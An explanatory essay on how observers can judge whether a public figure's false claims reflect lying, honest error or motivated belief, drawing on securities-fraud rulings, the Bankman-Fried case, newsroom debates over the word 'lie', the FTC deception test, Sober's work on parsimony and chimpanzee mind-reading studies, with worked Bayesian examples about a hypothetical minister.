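Courts applying the 2007 test have sometimes preferred the innocent explanation. In 2011 the Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected a claim that the brokerage Oppenheimer had knowingly misled an investor about auction-rate securities, which are debt whose interest rate is set at regular auctions. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012), the judges found it more compelling that the market's sudden collapse "caught Oppenheimer and its employees off guard".

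The Supreme Court found for the accusers in another 2011 case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*, about reports that users of a cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The law firm Simpson Thacher reported that the justices unanimously declined to make statistical significance a fixed requirement for disclosure. On scienter, they thought the alleged facts strongly suggested that the company kept quiet because it understood how the market would react, not because it considered the reports meaningless.

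Judges still disagree about how closely shareholders must describe internal documents they have never seen. In 2024 the Supreme Court took up a suit against the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had allegedly played down how much of its revenue came from cryptocurrency miners. The shareholders relied on former employees and an outside estimate of sales. That December the Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal without ruling on it, leaving the 2007 test unchanged.

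### Who chooses the numbers

Nobody has counted how often chief executives who make false optimistic statements are lying, so starting odds of 1:4 are a guess, and partisans can pick whichever guess suits them. Scalia made a similar complaint about the owner of the falcon, who might well feel sure that B was guilty. He wrote that this would prove only that nobody should judge his own cause.

An observer can partly avoid the problem by reporting how strong the evidence is and leaving the starting odds to the reader. With the overlap removed, the facts in the two-way comparison favoured deception over misinformation by a ratio of 3.6. A reader should end up thinking deception more likely than misinformation if they first gave it more than about a 22% chance, but not if they gave it less. Readers who start with different odds can accept the 3.6 and still debate those odds, perhaps by looking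 at how the executive's earlier claims turned out.

Partisans can also skew the likelihood ratios and the list of explanations, which is harder to notice. One check is to settle the figures before learning the speaker's party, or at least to ask whether they would seem fair for a politician on one's own side. This won't stop someone determined to cheat, but it helps an honest person who hasn't noticed that he treats a missing memo as suspicious in one party and as ordinary muddle in the other.

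Even without bias, the figures are uncertain enough to change the answer. In the two-way comparison, the probability of deception would be 31% if the ratio for the reports of weak demand were 3 instead of 6, and 60% if it were 10. Careful people could defend either ratio. An observer should therefore say that the evidence leaves the question open, and look for evidence that would narrow the range. In Notebaert's case, that was the forecasts his staff had given him, which the shareholders could not obtain until the courts let the suit proceed.

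## The fourth view: judge the pattern and leave motive open

A court could make the company hand over its forecasts to Notebaert's shareholders. A customer, a voter or a charity dealing with someone who keeps getting things wrong usually can't force disclosure, and may have to decide soon what to do. In *enemies vs malefactors*, Soares advises responding to the pattern of harm without waiting to determine the person's intent.

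Six years earlier Soares had called the expectation of good intentions a public good, and he still thinks conscious malice is uncommon. He argues that most people who exploit a community never plan to. They tell themselves stories that justify each thing they do, and they may sincerely try to live by the group's values while drifting towards the money or status it offers. Soares suspects this is partly because people are good at detecting hostile intent, so someone who has none, even in private, is harder to catch. Communities that defend themselves only against people with proven bad intent will therefore miss most of the harm.

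Soares suggests using "malefactor" for anyone with a pattern of causing harm, whatever they intended, and reserving "enemy" for people who intend harm, such as wartime spies. He thinks arguing about whether a malefactor is malicious should count as recreation.

Soares's rule covers people whom Davis's algorithmic intent would miss, because it doesn't require the harm to serve any aim. One reply to the essay describes a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them reason better. The colleague fixed each mistake, then hurt someone in a new way. These errors look honest on Davis's test because each one stopped after correction, but people still had good reason to tell the colleague to give up the whole activity.

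### What the trial settled about Sam Bankman-Fried

Soares wrote in early 2023, a few months after the collapse of FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent donor to the effective altruism movement. Soares describes two popular theories about his thinking, in deliberately exaggerated form. In one, Bankman-Fried consciously used the movement to clean up his reputation, and would have said on camera that he meant to "exploit these EAs for everything they're worth". In the other, he was trying to do good, foolishly disregarded regulations and perhaps committed technical crimes, but never set out to commit fraud. Soares proposes a third theory, that minds don't divide cleanly into malicious and negligent. Someone in Bankman-Fried's position could have had good intentions and also excuses that each sounded reasonable but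 did not fit together.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that, in the court's view of the evidence, Bankman-Fried had told customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political contributions and investments, and had falsified business records to hide the transfers. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. He also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at trial.

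The verdict contradicts the theory that he never intended fraud, but it does not establish that he despised the people he took money from. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, explains that prosecutors did not have to prove he wanted his customers to lose anything. Under a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, a person who uses a material misstatement to trick others out of money commits fraud even if he hopes they will come out ahead. Some of the investments did well, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic that helped repay customers, but the appeals court called any rise in their value irrelevant. So he may have expected to pay everyone back. In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in such trials, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

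The trial therefore dealt with what he believed and intended, and left open why he did it. Soares's account blurs this distinction. It covers the scheming villain and the self-deceiving idealist, but hardly covers a man who knowingly deceives people for a cause he thinks is good. One reader of the essay gave the example of a company director who signs accounts he knows to be false. In law, the director has a guilty mind even if he says he did it for a vital cause. Soares thought that most of the bad actors in his circles had not crossed "bright red lines", but his best-known example turned out to have crossed one.

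This weakens the psychology more than the practical advice. Another reader compared two exchanges that both promise to keep customers' Bitcoin in a vault. One does, and the other spends it on its founder's expenses. An auditor can tell them apart by checking the vault, without any theory of the founder's character.

Soares also wants people to act on earlier warning signs, but he describes these only as obvious in hindsight. As an invented example, suppose 20 of a movement's 1,000 leading members are seriously harmful, and the signs appear in 80% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980. The signs would then pick out 16 harmful people and 49 harmless ones. That is accurate enough for choosing whose accounts to inspect, but expelling everyone on the list would wrong about three people for each harmful person removed. Soares admits he doesn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without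 a lot of this damage.

### Newsrooms and the word "lie"

In January 2017 President Donald Trump again claimed that he would have won the popular vote if not for millions of illegal ballots. The Cardiff essay judged a similar tweet negligent. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, put the number of illegal ballots at 3 to 5 million. Sullum (2017), in *It's Not a Lie If Trump Believes It*, points out that Ohio found unauthorised immigrants had cast 44 of the 8.4 million votes in two elections it reviewed. The *New York Times* had called the claim "baseless" in November, but in January it used the word "lie" in a headline.

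The American public radio network NPR refused to call Trump's statements lies. Its correspondent Mary Louise Kelly was willing to call them false, but she told listeners that a lie requires an intent to deceive, which she could not establish "without the ability to peer into Donald Trump's head", as GBH (2017) reported. Time Inc. took the same view, according to Fortune (2017), a magazine it then owned. In a column answering several hundred angry emails, NPR (2017) reported that the Associated Press had also avoided the word, and that the *Washington Post* had used it mostly on its opinion pages.

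Common Dreams (2017) quoted the journalist Sam Biddle's objection that, by this definition, nobody could ever call anyone but himself a liar. Biddle is right about Kelly's argument if she meant it literally. Jurors can't read minds, but they infer intent from conduct and documents, as the jury did with Bankman-Fried. NPR did not quite mean it literally. Its head of news, Michael Oreskes, accepted that a speaker could repeat a falsehood so often that his intent became clear, though Oreskes would not say how often. Elizabeth Jensen, the network's public editor, thought Trump's claim had arguably passed that point.

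Sullum doubts that repetition was enough. Trump obviously wanted to believe that he had won the popular vote, and he tended to dismiss any source he thought hostile. When members of Congress expressed doubts, he reportedly told them a story about a golfer, or a golfer's friend, who had seen suspicious-looking people queuing to vote in Florida. It is hard to see why a calculating liar would expect that story to convince anyone. But Trump's lawyers had opposed a recount in Michigan by arguing that all the available evidence suggested an election untainted by fraud. Trump reconciled the two positions by saying that the fraud had helped only his opponent and had not mattered much in the states he won. Sullum calls this an awfully convenient belief, but its convenience doesn't show that Trump didn't hold it.

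Another reason Jensen gave for avoiding the word is that a listener who switches off on hearing "lie" never hears the evidence. She quoted Tom Rosenstiel, a writer on journalism, who advised reporters to call a statement false and then lay out the proof. This may be good advice, but it doesn't depend on whether intent can be known, since it would apply equally to a proven lie.

NPR's practice amounts to the razor of silence, since its reporters neither asserted nor denied that Trump meant to deceive. But listeners could still hear a denial. One, Ellen Royse of Maryland, complained that reporting falsehoods without calling them lies credited the administration with "innocence or confusion". Grice's account of implicature suggests why. If a reporter calls a claim "false" when everyone knows "lie" is available, the audience may conclude that "lie" doesn't fit. The reporter can cancel that inference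 by adding that nobody has established whether the president believed his claim.

Once somebody has established intent, a weaker word than "lie" becomes misleading. A report that Bankman-Fried "made inaccurate statements about customer funds" would be true, but readers who knew nothing about the trial would think he had been confused. A newsroom that avoids "lie" should at least report the finding of intent in other words, as the Associated Press did by writing that he "defrauded" people.

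### The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, polices advertising in the United States, and it can find a seller's claim deceptive without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone. The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to a congressional committee. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if:

1. it is likely to mislead consumers, whether or not it has yet misled any;
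2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The commission considers the overall impression an advertisement makes. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. But the seller isn't responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the commission's example of a few people believing that "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the test is what an ordinary member of that group would understand. This approach resembles the first four of the five steps for checking a public claim, but omits the fifth, which concerns the speaker's mind.

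The D.C. Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1977) concerned two advertisements from the energy crisis of 1973–74. Chrysler said that its small cars used less petrol than the Chevrolet Nova, and cited tests in *Popular Science* magazine. Its six-cylinder cars had beaten the Nova, but its V8 models did worse than comparable Novas. Roughly a quarter of the Plymouth Valiants and a third of the Dodge Darts Chrysler sold had V8s. Executives testified that they had meant only the six-cylinder cars, and the campaign's other twelve advertisements specified that engine.

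The commission conceded that Chrysler had not meant to mislead anyone. The judges still upheld the finding of deception, noting that an advertiser's good faith is no defence. But they struck out two of the four paragraphs in the commission's order, which would have restricted what Chrysler said about any test. They thought this went too far for a violation that was unintentional, had ended and had affected two of fourteen advertisements.

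What a company knew, or should have known, can also determine whether it must pay. One legal route to refunds requires conduct that a reasonable person would have known was "dishonest or fraudulent", according to *Striking the Proper Balance* (2021). To win civil penalties for a practice it has already ruled deceptive, the FTC must prove that the company knew the practice was deceptive.

| What the commission wants | What it must show about the company's state of mind |
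|---|---|
| An order to stop the claim | Nothing |
| Refunds, by this route | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalties, by this route | The company knew that the conduct was unfair or deceptive |

Even the basic test sometimes depends on what the seller believes. A claim he phrases as his opinion may be deceptive because he doesn't honestly hold that opinion.

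### What a pattern does not tell you

A pattern of harm can show that something is wrong without showing how to fix it. One reader of Soares's essay used to race bicycles with a man whose unsporting behaviour gave him an advantage. In the worst incident, the man accepted a drink from a rider on another team and threw the bottle, still half full, into a ditch. The team came close to expelling him, but the person responsible for the decision was so astonished that he talked to the man first. The man knew he was being obnoxious but had no idea how badly he was breaking the sport's norms. He seemed sorry and behaved much better afterwards. The team also learned that new riders could get through most of a season without understanding the norms, which expelling him would not have revealed.

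Another reader suggested routinely telling the person about the harm and seeing what they do, much like Davis's correction test. The same reader warned that a clever enough manipulator can behave exactly like an innocent person, and a third reader added that some well-meaning people never change, however kindly anyone explains the problem. So the person's reply to a warning is useful evidence, but their behavior over the following months is better evidence.

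A rule that ignores motive can also punish honest error as severely as fraud, and so discourage people from speaking. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a dam is unsafe. If she warns people, she gains 1 unit of reputation if she is right and loses 2 if she is wrong, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If her critics treat a mistaken warning like a fraudulent one and the loss rises to 10, she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and an engineer who thinks only of her reputation keeps quiet about a dam that is probably dangerous. Reserving the heavy penalty for people who knew their claim was false avoids this, because an honest engineer never expects to face it.

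The worry is smaller in advertising, where the seller usually knows his product and can check a claim before printing it. A later FTC policy statement based on the same test expressly applies only to commercial speech (FTC, 2016). Extending the test to politics would let a government agency decide which of its critics' claims were likely to mislead reasonable voters.

### Decisions that can and cannot wait for a motive

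An observer can find out whether a decision depends on motive by listing the explanations that are still plausible and asking what to do if each were true. If the answer is always the same, the observer can act now. When the transport minister gives her third wrong date, parliament should stop relying on her forecasts, ask an auditor for monthly figures and require her to correct the record, whether she lied, believed the contractor or never read the report. Reporters can print that the date was wrong and check her next one before repeating it. These measures do little harm to an honest minister, and parliament can drop them if her dates start being right.

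Calling her a liar or punishing her for deceit is different, because both depend on a claim about her mind. Parliament also needs to know what went wrong before it can choose a lasting remedy. Better briefings would help a minister whose officials misinformed her, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest one from misleading Parliament. The reason she was wrong also matters when nobody can check what she says, as with a private assurance about a negotiation. Someone who was sincerely too optimistic about railway dates may still report a conversation accurately, but there is much less reason to trust someone who invented the dates.

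Removing a minister from office is a harder case. A pilot who nearly crashes three times can lose his licence without anyone asking whether he was drunk, careless or badly trained, because the licence depends on his flying safely. A prime minister can also replace a minister whose dates are always wrong, as long as he presents it as a judgement on her performance. But if her officials supplied the wrong dates, her successor will soon announce wrong dates too.

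## Is the simpler account of a motive more likely to be true?

Parliament can replace the transport minister without settling why her dates were wrong. People who do want to settle it often argue that the simplest explanation is the likeliest, but they use this argument to support opposite explanations. Under Hanlon's razor, a wrong briefing is enough to explain a wrong date, so there is no need to suppose she lied. Davis would reply that a single aim explains eight wrong dates more simply than eight separate mistakes do.

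The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that "prefer the simpler theory" covers several different arguments, each of which needs its own justification. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018) he describes three. A simpler theory may make the evidence more probable, predict new data better, or have been more probable before the evidence came in. Reviewing Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, Steel (2016) notes that such arguments need not assume that the world is simple, but do rely on assumptions about the case at hand. Sober writes about species, equations and animal minds, so applying his arguments to a politician's motives goes beyond anything he claims.

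### One cause or several

Sober distinguishes how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence from how probable the hypothesis itself is. In a lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin, he gives the example of noises in an attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, noise would be very probable, but nobody who hears a noise should conclude that there are gremlins. When Sober says that evidence favours one hypothesis over another, he is referring only to the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence.

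By this test, a common cause often does better than separate causes. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which could have evolved once if the two share an ancestor but must have evolved twice if they don't. The same reasoning applies to politics. Suppose two ministers quote the same wrong figure. If each had a one in 100 chance of making the error independently, the chance of both making it would be one in 10,000. If they read from a shared note, and one in 100 such notes contains the error, the chance would be one in 100. The coincidence is therefore 100 times as probable with a shared note. But the note may contain an honest typing error, so this comparison is not yet evidence of intent.

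A similarity can also be evidence against a common cause. Sober imagines a gene that leaves people barely able to have children. If two people both carry it, they are less likely to be siblings, because their parents would have been unlikely to have two children. Similarly, if a government's press office reliably catches crude errors, a crude error shared by two ministers suggests that neither got it from the press office.

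### Simple models and new data

Sober's second argument comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more adjustable parameters, meaning numbers that an investigator sets to fit the data, usually matches old data better. It also fits accidents in the data that won't recur, so it often predicts new data worse, a fault statisticians call overfitting. Akaike proved in 1973 that, under certain assumptions, this score estimates how well a model will predict:

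score = log-probability of the data under the fitted model − number of adjustable parameters

Sober gives the example of two large fields of corn, where samples of 100 plants from each have average heights of 56 and 52 inches. In one model the two fields have exactly the same average height, and in the other they differ by whatever amount fits the samples best, here four inches. The equal-height model is almost certainly false, since two fields of thousands of plants are very unlikely to have exactly the same average. But it may predict the next samples better than the other model if most of the four-inch gap was due to chance.

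Davis advises assuming a goal when doing so predicts behaviour best, but a simple false model can predict better than a complicated true one. A reporter may find that "she says whatever suits her" predicts the minister's statements better than a full account of her reading, meetings and moods. He would then have a good reason to use it for prediction, but he would not have shown that this is how her mind works.

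### Are simpler stories more probable from the start?

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations have higher prior probabilities. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A straight line is a special case of the general formula for a parabola, with the squared term set to zero. Whenever the line is right, the general formula is right too, so the line can't be more probable. According to Velasco's (2018) review of *Ockham's Razors*, Sober sides with Popper here. A defender of Jeffreys can answer by comparing the line only with curves that bend. Probability theory then allows the line to be more probable, but doesn't require it.

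Popper's point applies to any story about a motive. Adding a detail can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the minister lied. If half of such lies are meant to protect a contractor, the chance that she lied for that reason is 10%. If her senior official would know about it in half of those cases, the chance of the full story is 5%. The full story may sound the most convincing because it explains the most. A letter from the contractor could make it far more probable, but the simpler claim that she lied would still be at least as probable.

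Popper's rule can't rank a lie against an honest mistake, since neither is a more detailed version of the other. *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) reviews several other reasons to think simpler theories more probable. One is that there are more complicated theories than simple ones, so even if the truth is as likely to be complicated as simple, each complicated theory gets a smaller share of the probability. This fits motives quite well. A minister can lie for many reasons and with many accomplices, so any particular story about a lie may be less probable than "she misread the table". But the probability that she lied is the total for all those stories, which could still be higher than the probability that she misread the table.

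Others defend the razor as advice about how to investigate. *Occam's Razor* (2016), a page of research notes, calls the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true "flat-out contradicted by experience". It favours the philosopher Kevin Kelly's proposal that people who stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reach the truth sooner, though Kelly's proofs depend on debatable definitions of "complexity" and "faster". On this defence, a reporter may start with the possibility that the minister was wrongly briefed, because it is quick to check, but he learns nothing about the minister from the choice to start there.

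### What follows when error would be enough

Sober thinks the razor of silence, which leaves a claim out, is unproblematic, but he sees a problem with the razor of denial, which says the claim is false. A can't be less probable than "A and B", so leaving B out never increases the risk of error. But "A and not B" also adds a claim to A, so denying B can increase that risk. In the example of the minister with the wrong briefing, suppose that 30 of every 100 ministers in her position knew better. An observer who says only that officials misbriefed the minister is right in all 100 cases. One who adds that she knew the truth is right in 30, and one who adds that she did not know it is right in 70.

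Error would be enough to explain her claim, which is a good reason not to print that she lied, but it doesn't show that she didn't. Here she probably didn't lie, but only because 70 of the 100 ministers were fooled. If 70 had known better, the briefing would explain her words just as well, but she would probably have been lying.

Velasco thinks that Sober's argument for silence would apply to any belief, since dropping one makes it more likely that all the rest are true. Nobody thinks that is a reason to stop believing things. He also points out that denial is sometimes right without direct evidence. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery has no evidence about that ticket, but should still believe it will lose because its chance of winning is so low. An observer who denies that a speaker lied needs a similar reason to think a lie unlikely, such as a record showing that people in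 the speaker's position hardly ever lie about such things.

Scientists do sometimes deny that something exists because they don't need it to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the chemist Lavoisier, who thought that if chemistry could do without phlogiston, a supposed substance in things that burn, it was "infinitely likely" that phlogiston did not exist. Velasco thinks such denials are justified for kinds of thing that turn out to explain nothing. But everyone already accepts that lies exist. An observer who explains the minister's statement without a lie believes in one fewer lie, but in just as many kinds of thing. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Velasco cites, held that only the number of kinds matters, though others dispute this.

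Explanations that name a single motive have the same problem, because people usually act from several, as Scientific American has argued against simple explanations of human affairs. "She did it only for the votes" seems simpler than "she did it for the votes and out of loyalty", but it needs more evidence than "she did it partly for the votes" because it rules out every other motive.

### Do chimpanzees read minds?

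Psychologists who study animals have a rule much like Hanlon's razor. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an animal's act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Many researchers treat this rule, known as Morgan's canon, as a form of Occam's razor, but Morgan did not. He warned that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of an explanation's truth, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and thought the seemingly simple explanation was often the one that credited animals with human traits.

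Morgan justified his canon by evolution. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning from two premises: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If an animal's behaviour shows no sign of that advantage, there is reason to doubt that it has the higher faculty. These premises can be disputed, but they are about animals rather than the beauty of theories. Hanlon's razor needs similar support from facts about how often speakers err and how often they lie.

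Two appeals to simplicity conflict in the long dispute over whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see and know. Researchers call this ability mind-reading. Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* describes the central experiment, published in 2000 by Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues. The researchers put a low-ranking and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Given a slight head start, the low-ranking animals preferred the hidden piece. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

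Hare and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that this assumption neither explains more nor makes the account simpler. A chimpanzee might follow the rule that dominant chimpanzees leave food alone when something opaque stands between the food and their eyes. A mind-reader would have to notice the same barrier and then take the extra step of forming a belief about the dominant's mind.

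Tomasello and Call answered that the sceptics need a different rule for each experiment. In a later study, chimpanzees could steal food from a human in a booth by reaching through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. They preferred the opaque one, although the human could see both pieces of food, so a rule about hidden food doesn't explain their choice. The single assumption that chimpanzees understand what others see explains all these results.

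Nobody in this debate was writing about politicians, but the first two views of public claims make the same pair of appeals:

| | Fewest steps behind one act | One cause behind many acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Povinelli and Vonk: the animal follows a rule about behaviour | Tomasello and Call: the animal understands seeing |
| Public claims | Hanlon's razor: the speaker made a mistake | Davis: the statements serve an aim |

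Simplicity can't decide between the accounts in either pair, since each is simpler in its own way. Fitzpatrick thinks Tomasello and Call have the better case, but for a reason that has little to do with simplicity. Chimpanzees had probably met few transparent barriers, so it is hard to see how they would have learned a rule about them, whereas an animal that understood seeing could work out what to do. If chimpanzees had grown up among glass walls, that argument would fail, although the mind-reading explanation would be just as unified. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan likewise object to demanding more proof of an explanation merely because it seems more complex, and want researchers to consider evidence from evolution and ecology too (*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, 2017).

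### Eight errors in the speaker's favour

A calculation can illustrate the argument from one cause behind many acts. Suppose the minister has made eight independent mistakes, and all eight favour her. If her errors are unbiased, each has an even chance of favouring her, so the chance that all eight do is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. If a bias gives each error a 0.9 probability of favouring her, the chance is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Eight favourable errors are about 110 times as probable with the bias as without it. An observer who initially thought bias one-tenth as probable as unbiased error should now think it about eleven times as probable.

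The figure of 0.9 is generous to her critics, because they might have picked it after seeing the results. If they claim only that her errors tilt one way or the other by an unknown amount, they have to average over every probability from 0 to 1. The chance of eight out of eight is then 1/9, and the ratio falls to about 28. Huemer explains that a vague theory spreads its probability over more outcomes, so it gains less support when one of them happens.

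An even chance may also be the wrong comparison. Construction projects often finish late whoever announces them. If 70% of date errors run in the same direction for people with nothing to gain, the chance of eight in a row is about 0.06, and the tilt of 0.9 makes that run only 7.5 times more likely. An observer should find out how errors usually run before assuming that an honest speaker's errors would split evenly.

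Akaike's score similarly disfavours a list of separate mishaps. Using natural logarithms, the model in which every error has an even chance of favouring her scores −5.5. A model with one adjustable tilt fits perfectly, since all eight errors favoured her, and scores −1 after a penalty of 1. A model with a separate adjustable cause for each error also fits perfectly, but its penalty is 8, so it scores −8. Had only five of the eight errors favoured her, the single tilt would have scored −6.3, worse than even chances. Eight cases are too few for the formula to be reliable, but the example does show why a perfect fit is weak support for a model that adds a new cause for every error.

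### A tilt is not yet a lie

The ratio of 110 supports something that tilts the errors, and several different things could. A minister who lies whenever the truth is awkward would produce the run, and so would one who believes whatever comforts her. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 10:3:1 for unbiased error, motivated belief and deceit, and supposes that motivated belief and deceit would each tilt errors with a probability of 0.9:

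| Explanation | Starting odds | Chance of eight out of eight | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased error | 10 | 0.004 | 1 | 2% |
| Motivated belief | 3 | 0.43 | 33 | 73% |
| Deceit | 1 | 0.43 | 11 | 24% |

The count raises the probability of deceit from 7% to 24%, but motivated belief is still three times as probable as deceit, as it was before. The probability of a faulty planning formula would rise by the same factor.

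The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction between whether a common cause exists and what it is. Toddlers begin sorting objects into groups at about 18 months, when they also begin asking for the names of everything. The timing suggests that one change causes both habits, but psychologists still have to find out what changed.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, found the same gap in a test that Sober proposed, in which chimpanzees would choose between a clear and an opaque tunnel, and between a noisy and a quiet trapdoor. If separate rules govern the two choices, one should not help to predict the other once the stimuli are known. If one belief, such as "he will notice me", explains both, an animal that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet door. Andrews replied that an idea that isn't about minds could link the choices equally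 well. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, and a chimpanzee could think of the human as a detector that opaque tunnels and quiet doors don't set off. A correlation would show that something connects the two choices, but not that it is a belief about minds.

### Who chose the eight

The ratio of 110 also depends on where the eight errors came from. If the minister made 30 errors in all, with no tilt, and a critic searched them for ones that helped her, the chance of finding at least eight would be 99.7%. With a strong tilt, it would be practically 100%. The critic's list is almost equally probable either way, so it is almost no evidence of a tilt, even if every item on it is accurate.

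Choosing which speaker to examine can have the same effect as choosing which errors to count. If 256 honest ministers each make eight unbiased errors, on average one of them will have all eight in her favour. A newspaper that checks all the ministers but profiles only that one could make an honest person look dishonest. The selection doesn't have to be deliberate. Opponents have good reason to publicise errors that flatter a minister and little reason to mention those that hurt her, so the errors the public hears about are probably skewed before any critic starts counting.

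The remedy is to choose the claims by a rule that ignores the direction of the error, such as every opening date the department announced in five years, and to publish the errors that went against her too. Repeated errors are also not independent. If she made one mistake and repeated it eight times, the chance that all eight favour her is one in two, not 1 in 256. The twelve employment claims that Timms counted against Boris Johnson are strong evidence about how he responded to correction, but they are close to a single error when judging whether his errors tend to favour him.

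### Stray facts and conspiracy theories

Critics of a minister often collect odd facts surrounding her errors, such as a missing email, an early resignation or a meeting with no minutes. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley observed that conspiracy theories draw much of their appeal from what he called errant data, which are facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. A conspiracy theory can explain all of these facts with a single cause, which makes it look better than the official account.

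Keeley replied that even the best theory should not explain all the reported facts, because some of the reports will be false. Sober's gremlin example suggests another reason for caution. "They planned it and hid the evidence" would make almost any stray fact probable, including the absence of evidence. In Huemer's detective example, the detective can adjust each suspect's motives, abilities and whereabouts to fit the clues, so a theory with two culprits has twice as much to adjust as a theory with one. A theory that would have fitted almost any set of clues gains little support from fitting the actual ones.

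Keeley also thought that such theories require believers to distrust more people over time. When investigators find nothing, a believer has to suppose that the investigators are in the plot, and then that the reporters who trusted them are too. Eventually he must distrust so many people that he has little left to base any belief on.

Charles Pigden answered in *Complots of Mischief* (2006) that Keeley had found nothing wrong with conspiracy theories as such. Pigden argued more broadly that people conspire all the time, as the history of coups, assassinations and Watergate shows, so refusing to believe in conspiracies would mean rejecting much of recorded history. M R. X. Dentith argued in a 2016 paper that the low starting odds people give to conspiracies depend on how they define "conspiracy". In a 2019 paper, Dentith argued that the supposed faults in the evidence for conspiracy theories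 also occur in the evidence for theories nobody calls conspiratorial.

Pigden and Dentith seem right about small conspiracies. A minister who agrees a misleading answer with two advisers has literally conspired, and there is nothing far-fetched about that. Keeley's argument about spreading distrust is stronger against plots that need hundreds of people to keep quiet. His advice about stray facts still holds after both replies, because it applies to any explanation. Even a speaker whose errors have a tilt of 0.9 will make some that go against her. A critic whose story accounts for every wrong date, the late email and the flood at the depot has probably mistaken some accidents for parts of a plan.

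### Telling deceit from motivated belief

More wrong dates won't show whether the minister is lying or fooling herself, because both explanations predict them. Researchers studying apes had the same problem and looked for a situation where the explanations predict different things. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, an experiment published in 2019, some apes learned from experience that a new barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through, though both kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which a man saw an object hidden under a box and went behind such a barrier while someone moved the object. Only the apes who had learned that the barrier was opaque looked towards the place where he would wrongly expect to find the object, though they had no earlier behaviour of his to learn from.

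Even this may not settle the matter, because Andrews had argued that an animal could learn from such a barrier that it can't do things there, without any idea of seeing. More recently, Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a reward-learning explanation for newer results with bonobos. But the method is sound, and we usually have more evidence about a minister than where she looks.

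The most useful evidence is what she did when acting on the false claim would have harmed her. Suppose she announces that new signalling will open in June, and in the same month signs a contract to keep the old signal boxes staffed until the following spring. Someone who expected the June opening would be unlikely to pay for that. If 60 in 100 deceivers would sign such a contract, against 15 in 100 sincere believers (who might want a margin of safety), the contract is four times as probable under deceit. Combined with the eight errors, it raises the probability of deceit from 24% to about 56%.

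Conflicting statements made to different audiences at about the same time can be stronger evidence still. A person can drift from one convenient belief to another over a year, but a minister who asks the Treasury for money on Tuesday because a programme is late, then tells another audience on Wednesday that it is on time, is unlikely to believe both. An observer should check that the two statements really conflict and that the minister, rather than an official, made both.

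How she handled bad news is also informative. A liar has to keep track of the facts, so she may ask for the figures and then restrict who sees them. Someone protecting a comfortable belief has reason not to ask. An unopened report therefore counts against deceit, unless someone described it to her by phone. If someone reads a figure and then immediately asks for it to be removed from a public document, that suggests deceit, though there can be innocent reasons, such as doubts about the figure's accuracy.

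This evidence bears on the speaker's motive only if it shows what she herself knew or expected. If her officials extended the signal-box contract without telling her, the extension shows that somebody in the department expected a delay, but not that she did.

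## How well do observers read the motives of public figures?

A signed contract or a leaked email can show what a minister expected, but most people who judge her have neither. They rely on her words, her manner, her party and what happened afterwards, so any odds they put into Bayes' rule rest on those impressions. Psychologists have tested such impressions since the 1960s, mostly with invented characters. They have found that people are quick to see bad motives in those they oppose and poor at detecting lies.

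### Expecting the worse of two motives

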